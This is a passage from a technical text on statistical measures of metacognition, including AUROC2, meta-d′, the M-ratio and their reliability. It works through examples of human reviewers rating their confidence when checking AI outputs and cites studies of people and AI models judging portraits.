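The other two indices use only the order of the ratings. Pairing each of A's right verdicts with each of her wrong ones gives 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs. She was more confident in the right verdict in 4,239 pairs (call this number C), more confident in the wrong one in 1,119 (D), and equally confident in 2,142 (T). The *Goodman–Kruskal gamma* ignores the ties, while *AUROC2* counts each as half:

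gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = 3,120 / 5,358 = 0.58

AUROC2 = (C + ½T) / (C + D + T) = 5,310 / 7,500 = 0.708.

So in about 71% of the pairs, counting ties as half, A was surer of the right verdict.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap | 0.128 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.33 | 0 | undefined |
| Gamma | 0.58 | 0 | undefined |
| AUROC2 | 0.708 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C gives the same rating every time, so his confidence can't be correlated with whether he is right. All his pairs count as ties, so his AUROC2 is 0.5, the value for confidence that carries no information.

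AUROC2 is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, an analyst calculates the shares of right and wrong verdicts that reached each confidence level. For A, 48% of right verdicts and 16% of wrong ones reached 95% confidence, while 78% of right verdicts and 46% of wrong ones reached at least 75%. The analyst plots the share of right verdicts against the share of wrong ones at each level, adds the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and joins the points with straight lines. The area under A's curve is again 0.708.

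Fleming and Lau prefer AUROC2 because phi and gamma change with how readily a person gives high ratings. Suppose A had to choose between "high" and "low" confidence. If she says "high" only where she now says 95%, her gamma is 0.66 and her phi is 0.28. If she also says "high" where she now says 75%, gamma falls to 0.61 and phi rises to 0.30, while AUROC2 is 0.66 in both cases.

AUROC2 depends on how many confidence levels a reviewer uses. A's score falls from 0.708 to 0.66 when she has two levels instead of three, because more of her pairs are ties. Her gamma goes up, even though her ratings carry less information. Comparing reviewers fairly therefore requires giving them the same scale and checking that they all use most of it.

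Readers also have to check the formula behind each name, because researchers use the same name for different measures. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls the confidence gap "discrimination" and gamma "resolution". Other researchers call the gap "resolution", and in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, "resolution" is a third quantity.

### Correlations across people

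A correlation across people between confidence and accuracy can be mistaken for a measure of discrimination, as in the deepfake study by Hashmi and colleagues. *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 1,667 adults who each judged 20 portraits, half real photographs and half AI-generated. Participants rated their confidence once, after the last portrait, on a five-point scale. More confident participants tended to be right more often, with a rank correlation of 0.379.

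A correlation like this can arise even when nobody knows which of their own verdicts are wrong. For example, half of a group might be right 90% of the time and report 90% confidence in every verdict, while the other half are right 65% of the time and always report 65%. Confidence and accuracy would correlate strongly across the group, but every member would have an AUROC2 of 0.5. Conversely, a group whose members all tell right verdicts from wrong ones as well as A does could show almost no correlation if they differ enough in how readily they give high ratings.

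Age probably explains part of the correlation between confidence and accuracy in the portrait study. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which first reported the experiment, gives correlations of 0.408 for phone users and 0.269 for computer users. Among the phone users, older participants were both less accurate and less confident. An older participant who knows that she is worse at this than younger people has useful self-knowledge, but she may still not know which of the 20 portraits she got wrong.

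Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the human figure compares people with one another. The AI models, however, rated their confidence in every judgement, so the researchers could calculate a confidence gap for each model. The gap was 9.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 8.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no equivalent gap for people. Kim and colleagues write that models have not overtaken human "calibration", by which they mean the balance between calling portraits real and calling them AI-made, which is a matter of the criterion.

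### Why easier work raises the scores

Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, traces AUROC2's dependence on difficulty to lucky guesses, which even an ideal observer can't identify.

Signal detection theory puts numbers on this. Take an observer who leans toward neither accepting nor rejecting and whose confidence uses all the evidence behind her verdicts. Her AUROC2 depends only on her accuracy:

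| Share of verdicts right | d′ | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| 84% | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 3.29 | 0.92 |

A's AUROC2 of 0.708 is close to the ceiling for her task, which is well below 1 because she is right 75% of the time. That ceiling assumes a very fine confidence scale. For someone who uses three confidence levels in the same proportions as A, the ceiling is about 0.69. A's score is slightly higher, but its standard error is about 0.04, so the difference is within sampling error.

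Suppose a colleague of A's is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC2 of 0.75. He discriminates better than she does, so his ratings would be more helpful to someone rechecking his verdicts. But he falls well short of his own ceiling of 0.80, so he makes worse use of his evidence than she does of hers. AUROC2 therefore suits a manager deciding whose ratings to rely on, while a researcher asking who has better self-knowledge needs a measure of efficiency.

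Servajean and Servajean found a real case of such a reversal when they tested AI models on several two-choice tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC2 when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. But DeepSeek's task was easier for it, and Mistral's model was more efficient once the researchers allowed for that. Across all their tests, AUROC2 had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′.

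### How meta-d′ works

Meta-d′ expresses discrimination in the same units as d′, so an analyst can divide meta-d′ by d′. Maniscalco and Lau introduced the method in 2012 and describe it in full in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014).

In the model behind d′, the evidence of a flaw, x, is centred on −d′/2 for sound outputs and +d′/2 for flawed ones, and the reviewer rejects an output when x is above her criterion, c.

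We can then treat confidence as the distance between x and the criterion c. She rejects with low confidence if x is barely above c and with high confidence if x is far above it. A three-level confidence scale therefore needs two extra thresholds above c for rejections and two below it for acceptances.

These thresholds determine how confident she should be when she is right and when she is wrong. Let Φ(v) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v, which makes Φ the reverse of z. Of all her rejections, the shares in which x passes some higher threshold t are:

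right rejections: Φ(d′/2 − t) / Φ(d′/2 − c)

wrong rejections: Φ(−d′/2 − t) / Φ(−d′/2 − c).

The denominators are her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. The formulas for acceptances are the mirror image.

Assume that half of A's errors are misses and half are false alarms, and that she uses the confidence scale in the same way for both verdicts. Her d′ is then 1.35 and her criterion is 0. Thresholds at 0.48 and 1.04 on either side of the criterion make an ideal observer use each confidence level as often as A did. The model then predicts these numbers of verdicts:

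| Stated confidence | Right, A | Right, ideal observer | Wrong, A | Wrong, ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72 | 71.4 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 75% | 45 | 43.9 | 15 | 16.1 |
| 55% | 33 | 34.7 | 27 | 25.3 |

Confidence can track correctness less closely than this. B's verdicts give the same d′, but he rated 20 of his wrong verdicts at 95%, while the ideal observer would have given that rating to about nine wrong verdicts.

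The last step is to run the calculation backwards. The analyst ignores the d′ that came from the verdicts and looks for the value that best predicts the confidence ratings. That value is meta-d′. In practice, a computer tries different values of meta-d′ and of the confidence thresholds and keeps the combination that makes the observed ratings most probable. It has to keep the thresholds in order and hold the criterion at its observed position relative to d′. Dividing the result by the actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*:

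M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

For A, the best-fitting meta-d′ is about 1.5, so her M-ratio is about 1.1. For B, both are zero. C has no M-ratio, because any value of meta-d′ fits a single unchanging rating equally well. A's M-ratio is very uncertain. Even if her d′ were known exactly, the 95% interval for her M-ratio would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

Fleming and Lau advise against applying the ordinary d′ formula to confidence by using the shares of right and wrong verdicts held with high confidence in place of hits and false alarms. The formula assumes two bell curves, but the evidence behind a reviewer's right and wrong verdicts follows bell curves cut off at the criterion. The result therefore changes with how freely she gives high ratings, which the formula was meant to prevent.

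### What the ratio means

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones as well as the evidence behind the verdicts allows, and a lower value means it does worse. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, describes a simulation in which d′ was 2. Adding random noise to the evidence behind the confidence ratings, but not to that behind the decisions, lowered the ratio to about 0.64 and left d′ unchanged.

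Fleming and Lau describe a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. But a reviewer whose confidence thresholds drift during a session, so that they give a rating of "90%" on weaker evidence later on, would also have a ratio below 1 without losing any evidence. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, therefore advises researchers not to assume that a low ratio indicates lost evidence or that a high one indicates extra evidence.

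A ratio above 1 is possible because people can base their confidence on things they did not use to reach the verdict. Fleming lists hunches, further thought after the decision and knowledge of other influences on one's performance. If a reviewer keeps checking the output before she rates her confidence, her ratio reflects the extra checking as well as her self-knowledge.

Dividing by d′ makes the M-ratio unreliable when d′ is small. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.1 and a meta-d′ of 0.3 has an M-ratio of 3, although both numbers are close to zero and the gap between them may be luck. Guggenmos explains why the suggested remedy of subtracting d′ instead of dividing by it fails. Someone who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d′ of about zero, so the difference is about −1 if their d′ is 1 and about −2 if their d′ is 2. They would appear to have less self-knowledge because they were better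 at the task.

The simpler indices can be corrected for difficulty in the same way. Rahnev calculates the AUROC2 that signal detection theory predicts from a person's d′ and thresholds, then divides the observed value by it. For A, this gives 0.708 / 0.688 = 1.03. This ratio is easier to explain than meta-d′ but depends on the same model of the evidence.

### Groups of reviewers and sources of noise

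Most studies of oversight compare groups, such as trained and untrained reviewers. Calculating an M-ratio for each person and comparing the group averages treats an estimate from 40 verdicts as if it were as reliable as one from 400. Short tests also leave empty cells, for example when a reviewer never gave 95% confidence to a wrong verdict. Filling these cells with a fraction of a verdict can distort the M-ratio, much as the correction for perfect scores distorts d′.

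Fleming's solution is a *hierarchical* model, which estimates everyone's efficiency together. It assumes that the logarithms of the individual M-ratios follow a bell curve, and it estimates the curve's centre and width along with the individual values. On a logarithmic scale, an M-ratio of 0.5 is as far below 1 as an M-ratio of 2 is above it. A reviewer with few verdicts influences the result less than one with many, and the model pulls her estimate more strongly towards the group's average.

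The hierarchical model gives a range of plausible values for the whole group's efficiency. Fleming applied it to seven patients with damage to the front of the brain and 19 healthy people, who had all judged which of two patches contained more dots. The patients' efficiency was clearly lower, but their range was wider because there were fewer of them. In his simulations with fewer than 100 verdicts per person, the hierarchical estimate was usually still accurate, while separate estimates for each person were often wrong.

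The model has two drawbacks for work on oversight. It pulls individual estimates towards each other, so researchers can't use them in an ordinary significance test, which assumes independent values. It also works with the logarithm of the M-ratio, so no one's M-ratio can be negative. If some reviewers are most confident when they are wrong, perhaps because the AI's most persuasive answers are also its worst, the model will estimate their efficiency as close to zero, even though their confidence is misleading.

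Neither version of the M-ratio shows why a person's confidence is imperfect. Katyal and Fleming point out that meta-d′ doesn't describe how people form confidence ratings, so it can't separate sources of inefficiency. Several newer models are meant to do this. In the *meta-noise* model, which Rahnev developed with a colleague, the thresholds for each level of confidence vary randomly from one decision to the next, and the size of this variation is the measure of metacognitive ability. *Knowing that you know that you know?* describes the *meta-uncertainty* model, in which people divide the distance between the evidence and the criterion by their estimate of how noisy the evidence is. This model measures metacognitive ability by how uncertain people are about that noise.

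Fleming and Lau describe another model, which assumes that people take two separate but related samples of evidence, one for the answer and one for the confidence rating. This model suits a reviewer who glances at the output again before rating her confidence. The choice of model can change the conclusions. When Guggenmos simulated people with a fixed amount of noise in their confidence reports, the M-ratio still dropped towards zero as their accuracy approached chance, so it did not fully correct for difficulty. Tests on real data have also found that the M-ratio depends somewhat on difficulty.

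### Accepting and rejecting rest on different evidence

These models all come mainly from tasks such as judging whether a striped patch tilts left or right, where evidence for one answer is evidence against the other. Checking an AI's work lacks this symmetry. A reviewer can point to a single invented court case, and that is enough to reject a legal brief. She accepts a brief because she has looked and found nothing wrong, which might mean that nothing is wrong or that she missed an error.

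Suppose Reviewer G judges 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. She rejects an output with 92% confidence if she finds what looks like a flaw, and otherwise accepts it with 70% confidence.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections | 60 | 5 | 92% | 92% |
| Acceptances | 95 | 40 | 70% | 70% |

G is perfectly calibrated, and her AUROC2 is 0.64. It is above 0.5 only because she knows that her rejections are more likely to be right than her acceptances. AUROC2 is 0.5 among her rejections alone and among her acceptances alone. Forty of her 45 errors are flawed outputs that she accepted, and a second checker could not use her ratings to find them among her 135 acceptances.

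The analyst can fix this, as with calibration curves, by treating the two verdicts separately. For rejections, she compares confidence in hits with confidence in false alarms, and for acceptances, confidence in correct acceptances with confidence in misses. Maniscalco and Lau extended meta-d′ in the same way. In oversight, the score for acceptances is usually more important, because an output with a missed flaw gets released, whereas somebody may look again at a rejected one. A reviewer could do better than G on acceptances by being less confident about outputs that she had skimmed or couldn't test.

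Separate scores need more data, since each uses only some of the errors. G made five wrong rejections, far too few for a usable AUROC2. The cause of a difference between the two scores is also hard to identify. A reviewer might have poor insight into her acceptances, or a mix of obvious and nearly invisible flaws might have made the two bell curves differ in width. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data from each explanation and found that a model based on the other could fit it well, so confidence ratings alone can't distinguish the two. Fleming recommends assuming equal widths unless a researcher has independent evidence about them.

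The ceilings in the table of ideal observers also assume that evidence comes in degrees. Some checks are closer to all or nothing. For example, a reviewer may either find the passage an answer cites and see whether it supports the claim, or have no idea. Suppose she finds the passage for 100 of 200 answers and judges all of those correctly. She guesses on the other 100, knows that she is guessing, and gets 50 right. She is right 75% of the time, like A, but her AUROC2 is 0.83. If A's task were like this, A's AUROC2 of 0.708 would leave plenty of room for improvement. A researcher should therefore consider what kind of evidence the task gives reviewers before describing them as nearly ideal.

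### Items that differ in kind

Meta-d′ works best when all items are about equally hard. Katyal and Fleming warn that varying the difficulty can inflate estimates of efficiency, because people can use difficulty as a cue for how confident to be. The effect can be large in oversight, where a single test may include summaries, calculations and code.

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 factual answers and 100 pieces of code, and half the items in each set are flawed. He is right on 90% of the answers and 60% of the code, with errors evenly split between misses and false alarms. He reports 90% confidence in every verdict on an answer and 60% in every verdict on code, so within each set his confidence doesn't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Yet pooling all 200 verdicts gives him an AUROC2 of 0.70, almost the same as A's, and an M-ratio of about 1.3, above the ideal value of 1.

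This score has some use. A second checker with limited time should start with his verdicts on code, as his ratings suggest, but could have reached the same conclusion from the file type. To learn whether a person's confidence adds anything to what is already known about the items, the analyst should calculate the indices within each kind of item.

When there are too many kinds for this, a *mixed regression model* can do the job. It predicts whether a verdict is right from the reviewer, the item and the confidence rating:

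log odds of being right = α + u + v + (β + w) × (confidence − the reviewer's mean confidence).

Here α sets the overall level, u is how much better or worse than average the reviewer is, and v is how easy the item is. β is the average effect of confidence, and w is how much each reviewer's effect differs from that average. Subtracting each reviewer's mean confidence excludes the kind of correlation across people seen in the portrait study. If β is positive, people tend to be right more often on the verdicts they are surer of, even among equally difficult items.

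For A alone, in a model without an item term, each additional 10 points of confidence multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.6. For the man who always reports 90% confidence for answers and 60% for code, confidence adds no predictive information once the model includes whether each item is code.

This approach can use items that only some reviewers saw, and it can include other influences, such as time spent or position in the session. It needs several people to judge each item to estimate the difficulty of single items. Its coefficient has a weakness in common with the confidence gap, because both depend on how widely people spread their ratings. The coefficient also doesn't correct for a reviewer's d′, so it measures discrimination, not efficiency.

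### Verdicts with more than two options

Reviewers can often do more than accept or reject work, such as send it back for changes, choose the best of four drafts or mark the line that contains the bug. Fleming notes that meta-d′ requires two kinds of item and two possible responses, and that AUROC2 may be the better choice when there are more. AUROC2 needs only a confidence rating for each verdict and a record of whether it was right.

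Servajean and Servajean point out that an analyst can force other tasks into the meta-d′ framework by relabelling every response as correct or incorrect. Some researchers refuse to do this because the model's assumptions may no longer hold. For example, a person who marks one suspicious line out of 50 isn't comparing a single amount of evidence with a single threshold. AUROC2 avoids that problem but still depends on difficulty, so comparisons between people with different accuracy remain risky.

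Information theory offers another measure that works with any number of options. It asks how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the verdict was right. For a probability p, uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Before seeing A's ratings, someone who knows that she is right 75% of the time has h(0.75) = 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each verdict. Her ratings split the verdicts into groups that are 90%, 75% and 55% right, which leaves an average of

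0.4 × h(0.90) + 0.3 × h(0.75) + 0.3 × h(0.55) = 0.73 bits.

The ratings therefore remove about 0.08 bits of uncertainty per verdict, roughly a tenth of the total, while B's and C's ratings remove none.

This measure doesn't assume normal distributions or require confidence to rise steadily with accuracy. But, like the resolution term of the Brier score, it doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. It also depends on difficulty, because when a reviewer is nearly always right, there is little uncertainty for confidence ratings to remove. As with ECE, chance inflates the score. Someone whose ratings were as uninformative as B's would average about 0.007 bits on a test of 200 verdicts with three confidence levels, and more on a shorter test or a finer scale.

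## How the indices behave: difficulty, bias and number of judgements

Theory predicts that AUROC2 rises when a task gets easier and that the M-ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small, but it doesn't show how much this matters in practice. Rahnev (2025) and Guggenmos measured such effects in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people make decisions and rate their confidence.

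Rahnev tested 17 measures. Five have no correction for accuracy: meta-d′, AUROC2, gamma, phi and the confidence gap. He also calculated a ratio version of each, which divides the observed value by the value signal detection theory predicts, and a difference version, which subtracts the predicted value from the observed one. The M-ratio is the ratio version of meta-d′. The other two measures, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from models of how people form confidence ratings.

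His six datasets covered 1,072 people who made two-choice judgements about simple displays, such as which of two squares held more dots. He excluded anyone who was right less than 60% or more than 95% of the time, or who gave the same answer or the same confidence rating on more than 85% of judgements. These rules would exclude Reviewer C, who always says 75%, and anyone who accepts 19 outputs out of 20. The results therefore describe people whose data suit the indices, and the indices could easily perform worse in a study of oversight where flaws are rare.

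### Spoiling the ratings on purpose

An index of discrimination should fall when confidence ratings become less informative. Rahnev tested this by corrupting real ratings. Starting from the first judgement in a block, he lowered the rating by one point if the person had been right and raised it by one point if they had been wrong. He skipped ratings already at the end of the scale, and stopped once he had changed 2%, 4% or 6% of the block's ratings.

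All 17 measures fell. Among 70 people who had each made 3,000 judgements, average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 as the damage increased. Because measures such as meta-d′ and AUROC2 have different scales, Rahnev divided each measure's drop by the standard deviation of its undamaged scores across blocks of the same length to make the drops comparable.

| Judgements in the block | Ratings changed (2%) | Average drop, in standard deviations |
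|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 8 | 1.04 |

With 50 judgements, the drop in score caused by worse ratings is about a third as large as the ordinary variation between blocks, so a researcher who saw one low score couldn't tell whether the ratings had got worse or the score was low by chance. With 400 judgements, the drop is as large as the ordinary variation. Relative to that variation, the drop roughly doubles when the number of judgements quadruples, as expected if random error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements.

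Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, while meta-uncertainty was little more than half as precise as the rest. Collecting more judgements will therefore reduce noise more than changing the index. Rahnev calls a measure that passes this test valid, but the test shows only that the score responds to how informative the ratings are. The score may also respond to things unrelated to self-knowledge.

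### Difficulty

Difficulty is the most important of these. Rahnev used three datasets. In one, 20 people judged the tilt of striped patches at three levels of contrast. In the other two, 466 and 484 people compared numbers of dots. Each person made both easy and hard judgements, and a clearer picture should not improve anyone's self-knowledge. Rahnev expressed the change from the hardest to the easiest judgements as an effect size (Cohen's d), the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

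| | No correction | Ratio version | Difference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Confidence gap | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

The uncorrected indices rose greatly as the task got easier. Dividing by the predicted value removes most of this dependence but slightly overcorrects, so scores fall a little as the task gets easier. Subtracting the predicted value overcorrects more, and scores fell by a statistically significant amount for all five difference versions in all three datasets. Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty also depended only weakly on difficulty, with absolute effect sizes of 0.29 and 0.06. But random noise reduces effect sizes, so the low figure for meta-uncertainty may partly reflect its imprecision.

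Guggenmos studied the same question by comparing people who differed in accuracy. His data covered 6,912 participants in 145 studies, but most analyses used only the 1,757 who had made at least 400 judgements and had a d′ above 0.5. The M-ratio is calculated by dividing by d′, so if luck makes someone's d′ too high, it also makes their M-ratio too low, and the two can seem negatively related even if they are not. Guggenmos avoided this by calculating d′ from one half of each person's judgements and the M-ratio from the other.

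For each one-unit rise in d′, the M-ratio still fell by 0.08 (standard error 0.03) and the difference meta-d′ − d′ fell by 0.17. Suppose training raises reviewers' d′ from 1 to 2, which takes an unbiased reviewer from 69% to 84% right, and their M-ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.72. Guggenmos's slope predicts a drop of about this size even if their self-knowledge hasn't changed.

The slope may not be entirely an artefact. Guggenmos points out that people who put more effort into the task may have less left for judging their own performance, which would produce a real negative relationship. But if people who are good at the task also tend to have better self-knowledge, the artefact would be larger than the slope suggests.

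Adjusting the difficulty for each person can make everyone equally accurate, but it mixes easy and hard items, which can inflate efficiency. Guggenmos instead recommends including accuracy in the statistical analysis, again using separate halves of the data. The hierarchical M-ratio does not solve the problem, since in his data it fell by 0.19 per unit of d′, more than the ordinary M-ratio did.

### Habits in rating and in deciding

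An index of discrimination should also stay the same when a person simply gives higher ratings. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021) studied how such indices depend on average confidence in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, and Rahnev used their method to test all 17 measures. The method recodes one set of ratings, for example on a four-point scale, into two sets on a three-point scale. Merging the two lowest levels produces a set with lower average confidence, and merging the two highest produces one with higher average confidence. Both sets come from the same verdicts and original ratings, so any difference between their scores comes from the recoding.

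When more of Reviewer A's verdicts counted as "high", her gamma fell, her phi rose and her AUROC2 stayed the same. Rahnev also found that gamma fell and phi rose in three datasets, with effect sizes of −0.61 and 0.81. But AUROC2 rose too, with an effect size of 0.51, so its advantage over gamma and phi is smaller than the theory suggests. The effect size for the M-ratio was 0.27.

Rahnev recommends repeating an analysis with meta-noise if a difference in confidence could explain the result, because confidence affects meta-noise and the M-ratio in opposite directions. If one group has both higher confidence and a higher M-ratio, and meta-noise also indicates better self-knowledge, a habit of giving high ratings is less likely to explain the result.

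There is much less evidence on readiness to choose one answer over the other (the criterion). Only one suitable dataset existed, with 10 people who each made 700 judgements in each of seven conditions. The experimenters changed how common each kind of stimulus was and how much a correct answer earned. The criterion moved a great deal, but none of the 17 measures changed significantly, and their correlations with the size of the criterion ranged from −0.04 to 0.21. With 10 people and only two levels of confidence, this study could have missed a moderate effect. The rarer kind of stimulus still made up 25% of the total, so the result is weak evidence about a workplace where 5% of outputs are flawed and the criterion may be far more extreme.

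### Reliability within a day and across days

A score that doesn't depend on difficulty or bias may still fail to describe a person, because it may change when they are tested again. Rahnev estimated reliability in two ways. *Split-half reliability* is the correlation between people's scores on their odd-numbered and even-numbered judgements. *Test-retest reliability* compares scores from different days. He measured it with an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people.

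| Judgements behind each score | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Split-half, d′ | Across days, M-ratio | Across days, confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The split-half figures need twice as many judgements as the table lists, because each half contains that number. They also improve suspiciously fast. A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

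new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.42 should raise its reliability to about 0.60, but the table shows 0.86. The corruption test also suggests that going from 50 to 100 judgements only halves the noise variance, which would again give about 0.60. The figures for 100 judgements and above may therefore be too high.

Reliability across days was far lower. All these figures come from one dataset. In it, 70 people judged whether a display contained more Xs or Os, making 500 judgements on each of six days. Rahnev notes that a separate study of 25 people also found low reliability for the M-ratio, but he wants his results replicated before anyone bases strong recommendations on them.

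If short tests were the only problem, going from 50 to 400 judgements should have raised the M-ratio's reliability from 0.16 to about 0.60. It reached only 0.42, which suggests that people's scores change from day to day, perhaps because they are tired or use the scale differently. Averaging out such changes requires testing on more days, not just collecting more judgements in one day. By the same formula, averaging the M-ratio over four days with 100 judgements each would give a reliability of about 0.54, compared with 0.42 for 400 judgements in one day. Reaching 0.80 would take about 14 days of 100 judgements each.

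The uncorrected indices were more stable. With 400 judgements, reliability across days was 0.73 for AUROC2 and 0.71 for both gamma and meta-d′. But these indices depend heavily on accuracy, which was itself stable, with a reliability of 0.84 for d′. Someone who is good at the task on both days will have a high AUROC2 on both days for that reason alone. Rahnev suspects that the uncorrected indices would be as unreliable as the M-ratio if everyone were equally accurate.

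Mean confidence was the most stable score, with a reliability above 0.86 even for 50 judgements. People's tendency to give high or low ratings is evidently much more consistent than their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Rahnev's main results do not depend on his software. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026), in *metasignal*, rewrote the analysis in another programming language and applied it to the same six datasets. They reproduced the effects of difficulty and bias almost exactly and the across-day reliabilities closely. Their version of the corruption test was too noisy to confirm his figures, and their comparison with his published averages did not include split-half reliability. An individual's meta-d′ or M-ratio could differ by up to about 0.14 between the two programs, because they search for the best-fitting value in different ways.

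### Implausible scores and ordinary studies

In Guggenmos's less carefully selected set of experiments, even among people with at least 400 judgements, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 judgements per person, the figures were 4% and 10%. Many of these values are probably noise, though a few people may really be surer when they are wrong, or may gain much better evidence after deciding.

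For studies with fewer than 600 judgements per person, he suggests replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1.6 with 1.6. The typical M-ratio was about 0.8, so the two limits are equally far from it. Replacing these values stops one extreme value from dominating an average, but it also gives a reviewer who is reliably more confident when wrong than when right the same score as one whose ratings are uninformative.

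He also found the M-ratio unreliable at the usual numbers of judgements. With fewer than 400, the correlation between scores from the two halves of each person's data was 0.6 or lower. On average, a person's score on one half was no closer to their own score on the other half than to the group's average. The correlation rose to about 0.7 with 400–600 judgements and 0.85 with 600–800.

Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but the two halves are alternate judgements from the same data, so the figures should be compared with Rahnev's split-half figures, which are far higher. Rahnev attributes the difference to the mixing of conditions in many of Guggenmos's studies, whereas his own analysis used large datasets and took one condition at a time. His stricter exclusions probably also raised his figures. A test of oversight that mixes summaries, calculations and code is more like Guggenmos's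 studies than Rahnev's, so researchers should plan for the lower figures.

Accuracy also affects reliability. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400–600 judgements, the reliability of the M-ratio was about 0.4 at 60% accuracy and about 0.8 at 80%. He recommends aiming for about 80% accuracy. Planted errors that are nearly impossible to find would therefore make self-knowledge hard to measure.

Guggenmos also examined five other features of the studies, and the timing of the confidence question mattered most. Among studies with at least 400 judgements per person, reliability averaged 0.83 when people gave their answer and confidence together and 0.51 when they rated confidence afterwards. This favours a single slider from "certainly flawed" to "certainly sound", which records both together. People may forget less of the evidence when they give both together, but the studies also differed in other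 ways that Guggenmos could only partly adjust for. An experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to the two formats would be more convincing. Reliability was slightly lower in studies that gave feedback, perhaps because people kept adjusting how they used the scale.

### What an unreliable score does to a study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reviewers with better self-knowledge let fewer serious errors through at work. The true correlation between the two is 0.5. She measures the M-ratio with 200 judgements, for a reliability of 0.29, and has a work record with a reliability of 0.80. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula for the correlation she should expect to observe:

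observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

= 0.5 × √(0.29 × 0.80) = 0.24.

Random error in either score blurs the relationship, and this weakening is called *attenuation*. It also affects the number of people she needs. A study has 80% power if it would find a statistically significant result 80% of the time when the effect is real. For a correlation r and the usual 5% significance level, the required number is

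N = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r)]²,

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function that makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly constant. If she could measure everything perfectly, she would need about 29 people. With an expected correlation of 0.24, she needs about 134.

If she ran the study with 29 people anyway, she would get a significant result only about one time in four. With so few people, a correlation has to be at least 0.37 to be significant, so any significant correlation would be larger than the one she was likely to observe.

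Rahnev's across-day figures show how she could trade judgements against people:

| Judgements per person | Reliability of the M-ratio | Expected correlation | People needed | Judgements in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 243 | 12,150 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 169 | 16,900 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 134 | 26,800 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 92 | 36,800 |

Testing more people for a shorter time requires fewer judgements in total. This suits studies that can easily recruit volunteers, though very short tests also produce more of the extreme values that Guggenmos found. If only 92 qualified reviewers exist, the researcher has to collect 400 judgements from each.

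The confidence gap has a reliability of 0.65 with 200 judgements, so she would need only about 59 people if she used it instead and its true correlation with the work record were also 0.5. But the gap rises with accuracy, so a correlation might show only that reviewers who are good at finding errors in a test are also good at finding them at work.

Noise also shrinks the observed difference between groups, such as trained and untrained reviewers. Karvelis and Diaconescu, who quote claims to the contrary from several papers, show that the observed difference is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, when both are measured in standard deviations. If reliability is 0.29, a true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.27, and the total number of people needed to detect it rises from about 126 to about 433.

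### Comparing conditions within the same people

An index that can't rank people may still show clearly that one way of presenting AI output leads to better self-knowledge than another. The explanation lies in the definition of reliability:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise).

Reliability can be low because the scores are noisy or because people differ little. In *Reliability and statistical power*, Krajcsi (2026) argues that researchers often confuse the amount of noise with its size relative to the differences between people.

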